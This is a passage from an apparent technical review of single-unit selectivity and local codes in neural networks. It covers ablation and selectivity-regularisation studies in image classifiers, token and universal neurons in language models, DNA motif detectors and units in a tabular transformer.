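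This network is a better test of the theory than AlexNet because it has only ten categories and reached 97% accuracy on its training images. One category was snowy mountains, and six units received exactly that label. Each of them was active for between 41% and 68% of the other pictures, although under the theory each unit should be active for only one category. But the theory concerns training images, and pictures from the web may activate units that the training images would not.

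The number of confirmed units also varies. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) applied the same 80% standard to a 64-unit layer of an InceptionV3, using the same collection of scenes, and confirmed 25 units instead of 32.

Other studies have looked for units that serve several categories. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examined the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, in effect its penultimate layer. It selected channels that mattered for two dissimilar ImageNet categories, which excluded channels for features shared by similar categories, such as two dog breeds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) grouped the image patches that most activated each channel in a late layer. For most of the mixed channels, the patches formed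 two or three groups, while one of the cleaner channels responded consistently to dog faces, which span many ImageNet categories.

All of these networks are small by current standards, and larger ones may have cleaner units. Dravid and colleagues offer a model of why. They rank features by how much each helps the network and suppose that it has a limited budget, proportional to its number of neurons $N$, for separating features from one another. If the usefulness of the feature at rank $r$ falls as $r^{-\beta}$, the best allocation gives it a signal-to-interference ratio of

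$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta},$$

and leaves all features beyond rank $r_0$ mixed together. With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 10$, for example, the fifth feature has a ratio of 3, so it accounts for 75% of the variance of its best neuron. A network with four times as many neurons would double $r_0$ and raise that share to about 94%.

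The model predicts that as networks grow, the most useful features become easier to read from single neurons, while most neurons stay mixed. It does not predict that those features will be the output categories. A neuron with 94% of its variance from one feature could also still fail the strict test because of a single image from outside the category. In their own check on vision models, Dravid and colleagues used only the top images for each neuron. Measuring recall at several levels of precision for the same neurons would show whether scale has brought any of them closer to coding for a category than AlexNet's butterfly units.

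## Removing, suppressing and tracking selective units during training

Recording a unit's activations shows how well it separates a category, but not whether the network's performance depends on that separation. Researchers have tested this in two ways. In ablation, they set a unit's activation to zero for every image and measure how much worse the network performs. In selectivity regularisation, they add a term that penalises or rewards selective units to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Most of these studies measure selectivity with CCMAS, which compares a unit's mean activation for its top category with its mean for all the others. Their results therefore concern units that respond more strongly to one category on average, which are much more common than local codes.

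### Small effects on overall accuracy

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated units in a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, they removed a channel by setting its whole map to zero. If networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should raise the loss most. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones.

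Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, while ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Pooling all the layers could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and late layers showed none. This may be because later layers depend on general features such as edges, which an early channel tuned to one category would supply less well.

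Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. Part of their evidence was that batch normalisation made channels less selective and the network less sensitive to losing them. Their employer, DeepMind (2018), summarised the result as showing that highly selective neurons are no more important than others.

Removing one unit at a time can miss the importance of a code that several units share. If a network has three similar Monarch units, losing one may barely affect its performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this objection in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They cite a study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger, who confirmed the result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

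### Large effects on single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations but also measured accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of place.

One conv5 unit in the AlexNet trained on places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. This makes it a poor test of whether a network depends on a category unit, because even a drop from 50% to zero in one class would lower it by only 0.14 points.

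For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest loss was 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the typical effect, since accuracy for some classes will fall by chance. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space, where the same bias applies, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when units were removed. This held for both AlexNet's conv5 and the last block of ResNet18.

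Removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class it affected most. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) likewise describes the two studies as using different measures of importance. The total size of a unit's weights predicted damage more consistently, since removing units with larger weights did more damage by both measures.

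A unit's selectivity for each class also helped to predict which class its removal would hurt most. A simple classifier trained on units from three AlexNets identified the worst-hit class for 38% of units in two others, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The bed unit shows why selectivity is an imperfect guide. Beds appear in several kinds of room, and the class worst hit by the unit's removal was youth hostels, not bedrooms. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

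To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed conv5 units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five of the 256 units lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference. Each class appears to rely heavily on perhaps a dozen conv5 units that also serve other classes. If a class depended on a single unit, the first removal should have done nearly all the damage, and if it depended equally on all 256, removing ten should have had little effect.

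The training method can move this reliance from one layer to another. When the researchers added 50% dropout to conv5, removing a conv5 unit did much less damage to the worst-hit class, while removing a conv4 unit did more. Reducing the damage from losing a conv5 unit is part of dropout's purpose. But Network Dissection also found far fewer concept detectors in conv5, so what the units responded to had also changed.

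### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses units it has learned to use. It can't show whether the network could have learned the task without them. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the loss to

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean CCMAS of the units in each layer, averaged over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down, and a positive $\alpha$ pushes it up. Averaging within layers first stops the wide late layers from dominating. The output layer was exempt, because its units have to be selective.

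Twenty copies of each network were trained at each setting. The main experiments used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no clear difference from normal |

Accuracy fell once mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Lowering ResNet20's mean selectivity from 0.22 to about 0.09 did not change its accuracy, and lowering it almost to zero reduced accuracy by about two points. In a third network, similar to VGG-16, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about one point.

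Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Accuracy fell even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, 0.1, falling to about 25% for ResNet18 at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, strongly promoting selectivity left many units permanently silent. Preventing this with a leaky ReLU did little to restore accuracy, which suggests that the silent units were not the main cause of the loss.

CCMAS can fall without any loss of information about the category. The invented Monarch unit had means of 5 for Monarchs and 0.5 for other images, and a CCMAS of 0.82. Adding 10 to every activation changes the means to 15 and 10.5 and the CCMAS to 0.18, yet the unit separates Monarchs from other images as well as before. A network could do something similar by raising a channel's bias. Leavitt and Morcos's checks suggest that this was not the main effect, because precision among the most activating images also fell,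 and adding a constant can't change precision.

They also tested whether the networks had moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, by searching each layer for the rotation of the activations that gave the highest CCMAS. Across the whole network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply rotated their codes. But in the last two convolutional layers, it stayed about the same whatever the penalty. Directions that favour particular classes therefore survived near the output, even when training discouraged single units from lining up with them. This fits the argument that a linear output layer needs separable classes but not category units.

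### Low layers and late layers

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the extra term to only the first three or only the last three layers.

| Layers affected | Lower selectivity, ResNet18 | Lower selectivity, ResNet20 | Higher selectivity, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | accuracy rises | little or no effect | accuracy falls |
| Last three | rises by less than half a point, for weak penalties only | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |

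They conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. This agrees with the layer-by-layer ablations, where the most selective early units mattered least.

It is more surprising that the networks did worse when training increased selectivity in the last three layers. Leavitt and Morcos had expected higher selectivity there to help, since the output layer is selective by definition. The proofs about neural collapse also give some reason to expect no harm, since they favour single-class units in the penultimate layer. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, more than enough for each of the 200 classes to have its own.

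That does not refute the proofs, because they concern how well a network fits its training images, not its accuracy on new ones. The extra term also acted on two layers below the penultimate one, where the proofs make no such prediction. A fairer test would apply the term to the penultimate layer alone and also report the training loss. The experiment does suggest that an ordinary classifier gains little from more selective units near its output. It does not show whether one-hot targets are the reason, because every network in the study used them.

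### An early peak in selectivity

If networks can do without most of their selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. To investigate this, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured CCMAS after each epoch.

ResNet-50 groups its layers into four modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all of them during the first epoch, and the rise was already visible after about a fifth of the training images. Over the next few epochs, selectivity fell quickly and then levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

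Selectivity in the fully trained network was highest in the last module, but it did not rise steadily from layer to layer. The final values below are approximate and were similar in ResNet18 and ResNet34.

| Module | Final selectivity | Trend with depth inside the module: ResNet-50 | ResNet34 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2–0.3 | falls | falls | falls |
| Second | 0.2–0.3 | flat | falls | falls |
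| Third | 0.4 | rises | rises | falls |
| Last | 0.7 | rises | rises | rises |

A study that sampled only a few layers of the first module could conclude that selectivity decreases with depth, while one that sampled the last module would find that it increases. In all three networks, selectivity rises towards the output within the last module, with no sign of a dip in the layers just before the one-hot targets. As in AlexNet, though, a higher CCMAS does not necessarily mean that units are closer to being local codes.

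Ranadive and colleagues then removed large numbers of channels, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from random removal. In the fully trained network, removing selective channels first did less damage than random removal in the first three modules but more in the last. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers, perhaps because they removed channels one at a time and duplicate channels made up for the loss.

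Removing the most selective channels from the first and third modules did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the effect of random removal hardly changed. The second module showed this pattern less clearly. Even when removing selective channels did the most damage, random removal did more in all three modules, so selective channels were still less important than the average channel. The most selective channels were also more selective in the first epochs than at the end, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training stage from that of selectivity.

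### Does the network need the peak?

Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three modules with $\alpha = -20$. When the penalty began at the start of training, accuracy was lower throughout. When it began after five epochs, the network was almost as accurate as normal, and starting after one epoch was only slightly more harmful. Increasing selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy. They conclude that class-selective units in early and middle layers are left over from a brief period when they were necessary for learning.

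Their explanation is that an untrained network behaves almost like a linear one, so all its layers can learn the same crude shortcuts to the classes at once. As evidence, they found that activations in early and late modules were unusually similar during the first epochs. ResNets also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and could carry class information from an early layer directly to later ones. AlexNet has no such connections, so its middle layers may not show the same peak. Even in ResNet18 and ResNet34, the early rise appeared only in the last two modules.

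The penalty itself may have done some of the harm. A network guessing among 1,000 classes starts with a cross-entropy of about 6.9. With $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.3 would add about 6 to the loss, almost as much as the classification task. A competing term that large could disrupt early learning regardless of which property it penalised. A penalty with $\alpha = -1$, applied from the start, made little difference, and a network trained with the strong penalty for only the first four epochs regained its lost accuracy by about epoch 20. The early peak in selectivity therefore seems useful for fast learning but not essential. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property of the activations would help to separate the effect of losing selectivity from the effect of a large penalty.

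### Limits of evidence from finished networks

Nearly all the surveys and strict tests of image classifiers examined networks after training. They can show which codes a finished network contains, but the early peak in selectivity makes them weaker evidence of what the network needed or why it learned those codes. A weakly selective channel in a middle layer could be left over from an early shortcut, and a middle layer without category units might have had more selective units earlier in training.

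The apparent effect of depth also depends on when one measures it. In ResNet-50, part of the difference between the last module and the others appeared only after the first epochs, as selectivity in the other modules fell. Changes at the end of training, such as the rise in silent units that Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found, also matter, and measuring at a single checkpoint can miss both early and late changes.

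These results don't show that middle layers briefly contain local codes, because Ranadive and colleagues measured average activations. A network in its first epoch also still misclassifies many images, so few of its units are likely to separate an ImageNet category perfectly. Recording recall at perfect precision alongside CCMAS at each epoch would show whether any unit comes closer to the strict standard at the peak. Tracking individual units would show whether the average falls because every unit becomes less selective or because a few highly selective units lose their selectivity.

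### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*IRIS* found a complementary pattern in vision transformers by tracking how strongly units prefer lines at a particular angle. Many units had such a preference early in training. Early and middle layers then gained more of these units, while deeper layers lost theirs. In the ResNets, early and middle layers lost selectivity for classes while the last module kept it. Together, the results suggest that layers begin with less distinct roles and specialise as training continues, although the two studies used different networks and measures.

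Two studies of language models also found that the time course depends on depth. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed neurons that recur in separately trained copies of a small language model. These neurons became more common throughout training, especially in deeper layers, where more than 90% of them persisted between checkpoints. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), a unit for the word "work" was selective only in lower layers at first, but later in nearly all layers. This is a single chosen example, but it differs from the ResNet pattern, in which early selectivity receded. Dravid and colleagues list the emergence of shared neurons during training as an open question.

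Recent interventions also give mixed results on whether selective units matter. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) examined a transformer trained on sound without labels. Silencing 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech reduced accuracy for those two emotions, while silencing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Silencing 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz instead improved accuracy for country and pop. As in the image networks, a unit's preferred classes only partly predict which classes its removal will affect.

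Kawamura and colleagues also compared this model with one of the same design trained on labelled sounds. Across eight collections of new sounds, the model trained without labels averaged 102 class-specific neurons per class, compared with 55 for the model trained with labels. Such neurons can evidently form without class labels. But the test classes were not the ones the labelled model had learned, so the comparison doesn't show that labels suppress units for the classes they name. The criterion also picked the most selective 1% or 2% of neurons in each model, however selective those were.

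*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) restored units instead of using the usual method of removing them. It identified 36 neurons that tracked speckle, a grainy image noise, in a network that reconstructs pictures. Resetting only those neurons to their activations for the clean picture did not improve the reconstruction. The neurons were selective for noise rather than a category, but the result supports Morcos and colleagues' main point that a unit's selectivity is not enough to predict the effect of changing it.

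## Language, genomic and tabular networks

In image classifiers, low layers respond to colours and textures, and average selectivity for categories is highest near the output. This may be partly because photographs of one category rarely share any pixels, so the first layer has nothing constant to detect. Some features of text and DNA are encoded the same way every time they appear, so these inputs are a useful test of whether depth itself matters.

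### Two sets of categories in a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its targets are one-hot, with one output for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many neuron studies use, has about 50,000 tokens. Its medium version has 24 blocks with 4,096 MLP neurons each, so no block has enough neurons for every token to have its own.

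GPT-2 is a transformer that processes tokens where a vision transformer processes image patches. Strictly speaking, its penultimate layer is the final state of the residual stream, which is rescaled and then passed through the linear output layer. No activation function acts on the individual numbers in that state, so most researchers study the MLP neurons instead. Those in the last block are the closest equivalent to AlexNet's fc7 units.

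A language model's input and output categories come from the same vocabulary, so a neuron can be selective for the token the model has just read or for the token it is about to predict. Selectivity for the token just read is much easier to achieve, because every "school" enters the network as the same list of numbers, apart from anything that marks its position. That token therefore has an invariant feature before the first layer. The next token has no such feature, because "school" can follow thousands of different phrases.

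### Word pairs and contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that indicate features of a text. They labelled more than 100 features, such as the language, the part of speech and the occupation of a person mentioned. For each feature they trained a sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe finds the best single neuron. If it does much better with a larger $k$, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

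Probing the early layers for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", revealed many single neurons that almost perfectly separated the full term from word pairs sharing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons were active for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so its top examples alone would have suggested the wrong label.

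Adding up the activations of three of these neurons nevertheless separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. If each word pair activates three neurons and no two pairs activate the same three, the neurons for "social security" add up to 3 when that pair appears and to at most 2 for any other pair. This works because only one pair can end at a given position, so two codes are never active there at once. The superposition catastrophe, which led Bowers and colleagues to expect local codes in memory networks, therefore does not arise. A hundred neurons contain 161,700 different sets of three, far more than the hundred pairs they could represent with one neuron each.

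The evidence that early layers share neurons among many phrases more than other layers do is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that such neurons should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. But a neuron that detects a single token could have the same combination, since it also has to stay inactive for most inputs.

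In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron was active for the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

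These neurons would probably still fail the strict test. Many of the code neurons did not activate on comments, and the French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. Another neuron had looked like an excellent detector of scientific paper titles, but fewer than half of its activations on ordinary text came from titles, and the rest came from section headings. AlexNet's Monarch units had the same problem.

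Context neurons resemble the object units in the scene-trained AlexNet more than they resemble output units. French is not one of the model's output categories, but knowing that a text is in French narrows down the next token, much as seeing a bed narrows down the type of room.

### Token detectors near the input

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) applied a much stricter test to Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLUs, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero. The researchers searched the lower half of each network for token detectors, neurons that respond to a group of one to five tokens. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

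The test for a token detector amounts to 95% recall and 95% precision. If a neuron's tokens make up one in 10,000 tokens of text, it can be active for only about one in 200,000 of the other tokens. No AlexNet unit in the 2020 study came close to this standard. A token detector can still fail to be a local code, because the test allows some misses and false alarms.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, fewer than one in 200 of the neurons in its lower half. Most detected variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below had not. Together, the layers covered more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

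Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can have dedicated neurons because they handle a limited number of simple patterns, while later layers handle too many distinctions in meaning for each to have its own neuron. Larger models also have more neurons available. In some lower layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens, while the upper half of the model had no such neurons. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception. All its neurons were active at some point, and they were less selective. This model rescales activations after each attention and MLP step instead of before, so this small design choice may affect how selective neurons are.

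Token detectors are selective for an input category, but over 80% of them lowered the output score of the token they detected, so they are not early copies of output units. One that responded to "school" lowered the score for "school" and raised the scores of words that might follow it, such as "district".

The two 2023 studies can both be right about early layers, although one found shared codes and the other found dedicated neurons. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but billions of possible pairs, so dedicated neurons can cover a useful share of the tokens but only a tiny share of the pairs. Even the largest OPT model had few token detectors relative to its size, which leaves plenty of neurons for shared codes. Voita and colleagues searched for detectors only in the lower half of the network, so their results do not show whether similar neurons exist near the output.

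### Neurons that raise or lower token scores

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran five GPT-2 medium models, trained from different starting weights, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models, then subtracted the correlation they would get after randomly rotating that model's layers. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

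Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed. Many had a clear interpretation, and several types were concentrated at particular depths.

| Type of neuron | Example | Main location in the 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | a particular word or letter | first two |
| Position in the text | active only near the start | first three |
| Previous token | previous token contains a comma | fifth to seventh |
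| Grammar | plurals, negation | no particular depth |
| Raises scores for a group of tokens | years from 1700 to 2050 | increasingly common after the midpoint |
| Lowers scores for a group of tokens | tokens with an opening bracket | last few |

The researchers identified the last two types from their weights, not their activations. If $w_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights with which a neuron writes to the residual stream, and $W_U$ is the output layer's weight matrix, the product

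$$W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. For some neurons nearly all of these numbers are close to zero, apart from a related group such as years or second-person pronouns. The shift from raising scores in later blocks to lowering them at the very end appeared in all five copies, and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

This is the clearest sign in the early language-model studies that neurons near the output are organised around output categories. These neurons affect groups of tokens, but a neuron can have a large effect on a group without being selective for it. Similarly, a large output weight from an fc7 unit in AlexNet to the Monarch class would not show which pictures activate that unit. Some neurons that lowered the scores for years were more active when the next token was a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that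 several neurons with partly independent errors together estimate how likely a year is. A high activation can therefore indicate that a category is plausible even when it lowers the model's confidence in that category.

Some late neurons had little to do with particular tokens. One in the last block barely changed the ranking of tokens but acted through the final rescaling step to raise or lower the model's confidence in its predictions. A layer just below one-hot outputs evidently has to carry more than category information.

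Universal neurons also tended to have large weights and strongly negative input biases. This weakens the 2023 evidence for shared codes in early layers, because neurons that each seem to respond to one clear feature show the same combination.

### Later work on MLP neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that removing these neurons significantly increased the model's prediction error. Universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predictions, even though the later layers gained more universal neurons during training. The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied were also most sensitive to damage in their early layers.

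It is less clear how universality changes with model size. Gurnee and colleagues found that 4.2% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small but only about 1.2% in GPT-2 medium, and wondered whether the share falls as models grow. However, the share was only 1.3% in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the number of matching neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, which supports the idea that the share falls.

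The 2024 study took the small share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour. But according to de Varda and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) showed that circuits traced through MLP neurons (sets of connected neurons behind a particular behaviour) can be as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. This makes neurons more useful for explaining a model, but it is not evidence of local codes, because each neuron in a small circuit may also take part in many other circuits.

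### Partly canonical axes in the residual stream

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues tested whether single units also matter in the residual stream of twelve language models from six families. For each unit in one model, they used one set of sentences to find the unit in another model that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the pair's correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the second model's activations, and again after searching for the rotation that gave the best match.

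The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original units had the higher correlation in all twelve pairs of models. They also matched linguistic features and recordings of brain activity better than randomly rotated units, though never as well as the best rotation. For one set of brain recordings, the correlations were 0.037 after a random rotation, 0.044 with the original units and 0.057 after the best rotation. The researchers call the units "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best possible set of directions.

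The advantage of the original units over random directions did not follow a single trend with depth.

| Compared with | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in other models | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.084 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Membership of a category, such as insects | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
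| Ratings of how things look, sound or feel | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.042 |

The last column covers the penultimate layer, which feeds directly into the one-hot output. Individual units stand out most in this layer for the two grammatical tasks, but least for agreement with other models. If one-hot targets generally made penultimate units special, the advantage should peak in this layer in more rows.

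In five sizes of Pythia, the advantage was close to zero before training and grew mostly late in training. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. If a residual unit receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it could inherit some of their selectivity.

They also note that the original units come much closer to the best possible directions in convolutional networks, and in the parts of the human brain that process sights and sounds, than in language models. Language may require each unit to serve more purposes, since the same activations have to carry grammar, meaning and context. But the units being compared also differ in kind, because convolutional units usually have their own activation function and residual units do not. Kapoor and colleagues found no measurable effect of rotation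 on the summary activations of vision transformers, which suggests that the type of layer matters as well as the task. Comparing residual streams in vision and language models with the same measure would separate the two explanations.

### DNA motifs in the first layer

The clearest exception to the image pattern comes from a network that processes DNA. Every cell in an embryo has practically the same DNA, but different types of cell keep different stretches open to the proteins that control genes. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) examined a convolutional network that takes a stretch of 512 DNA letters and predicts how open it is in each of twelve cell types of the zebrafish embryo.

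The researchers traced the prediction for each cell type back through the network to measure how much each unit contributed to it. They then tested whether a unit's contributions carried information about differences between cell types that the other units in its layer did not. They also tested groups of similar units, which might otherwise hide each other's effect. The test selected 112 of the 352 units in the five convolutional layers.

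Most of the selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type. In the second to fourth layers, units were often shared by several related cell types, such as those of the nervous system. AlexNet shows the opposite order, with its most widely shared features in the lowest layers.

The difference makes sense because of how DNA carries information. Proteins that control genes recognise motifs, short sequences of letters with a fairly fixed spelling. A motif can therefore be an invariant feature of the raw input. The paper's simulations include a filter that shows how a single unit can detect one. Each position in the input has four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. For an eight-letter motif $m$, the filter computes

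$$A_t = \max\left(0,\ \text{number of letters from position } t \text{ that match } m - 7\right).$$

An exact match gives $8 - 7 = 1$, while a single wrong letter gives 0. The filter slides along the sequence, so it detects the motif at any position. The highest value over all positions is therefore 1 for sequences that contain the motif and 0 for all others, which makes the unit a local code for the motif in the first layer. There are 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences, so a particular one would appear in less than 1% of random stretches of 512 letters.

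The trained DNA network's first-layer filters cover 21 letters, enough for many complete motifs. AlexNet's first-layer filters, by contrast, are too small to cover a butterfly, whose appearance also changes with distance, angle and light. One first-layer unit in the DNA network matched the motif of the protein GATA2 and was specific to endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. This match fits GATA2's known role in endoderm, although the network had been given no information about motifs.

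A unit that is a local code for a motif is not necessarily a local code for a cell type. The researchers measured how much units contributed to predictions, not whether a unit's activations for one cell type were separate from its activations for the rest. A unit might detect a motif that occurs in many kinds of open DNA and still influence mainly one output. Motifs from the GATA family were common among the patterns for two cell types, endoderm and lateral mesoderm.

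The test set also made specific units easier to find, because it contained the 1,500 stretches most specific to each cell type. Width may have helped the first layer, which has 128 units compared with 64 in each of the next three. The network's designers penalised activity in every layer except the first because they expected cell-type-specific concepts to emerge deeper in the network, but the first layer became specific without the penalty.

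This network learned from graded measurements, so it provides no evidence about the effects of one-hot targets. However, it supports the argument about invariant features. A first layer can evidently contain units tied to one output category when the raw data contains a reliable sign of that category.

### Diagnoses in tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* studied a similar question in TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. The researchers gave it records from hospital emergency departments and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care. They then compared the activations of the 192 units in each of its twelve layers with the patients' diagnosis codes, which were not the categories the network had to predict.

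They first measured how much information each unit carried about each diagnosis. A unit's surprisal for a diagnosis is

$$-\log(\text{share of all units that carry at least as much information about it}),$$

and its selectivity is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by its total surprisal for all diagnoses. For each task they picked the unit and diagnosis that best combined the two scores.

| Task | Layer of the best unit | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Statistically significant |
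|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 12 | congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | yes |
| Admission to hospital | 8 | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | yes |
| Death in hospital | 9 | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | no |
| Critical outcome | 1 | transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | no |

The first-layer unit shows why both scores are necessary. With 2,304 units, a surprisal of 7.74 means that no other unit carried as much information about transport accidents, but that diagnosis accounted for only 30% of the unit's total surprisal. The unit in layer 12 was more selective, even though about four others carried at least as much information about congenital conditions.

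*In Search of Grandmother Cells* found no units that responded only to one diagnosis, and most units were neither informative nor selective. The four best units came from early, middle and late layers, so the paper suggests that concepts may have no preferred depth in this network, but four units are too few to establish this. The two significant results both came from the upper half, which would happen a quarter of the time if depth made no difference. Both scores compare units with one another, so a unit can rank highly even if it carries little information about a diagnosis. A better test of depth would count the selective units in every layer, using a measure that does not depend on rank.
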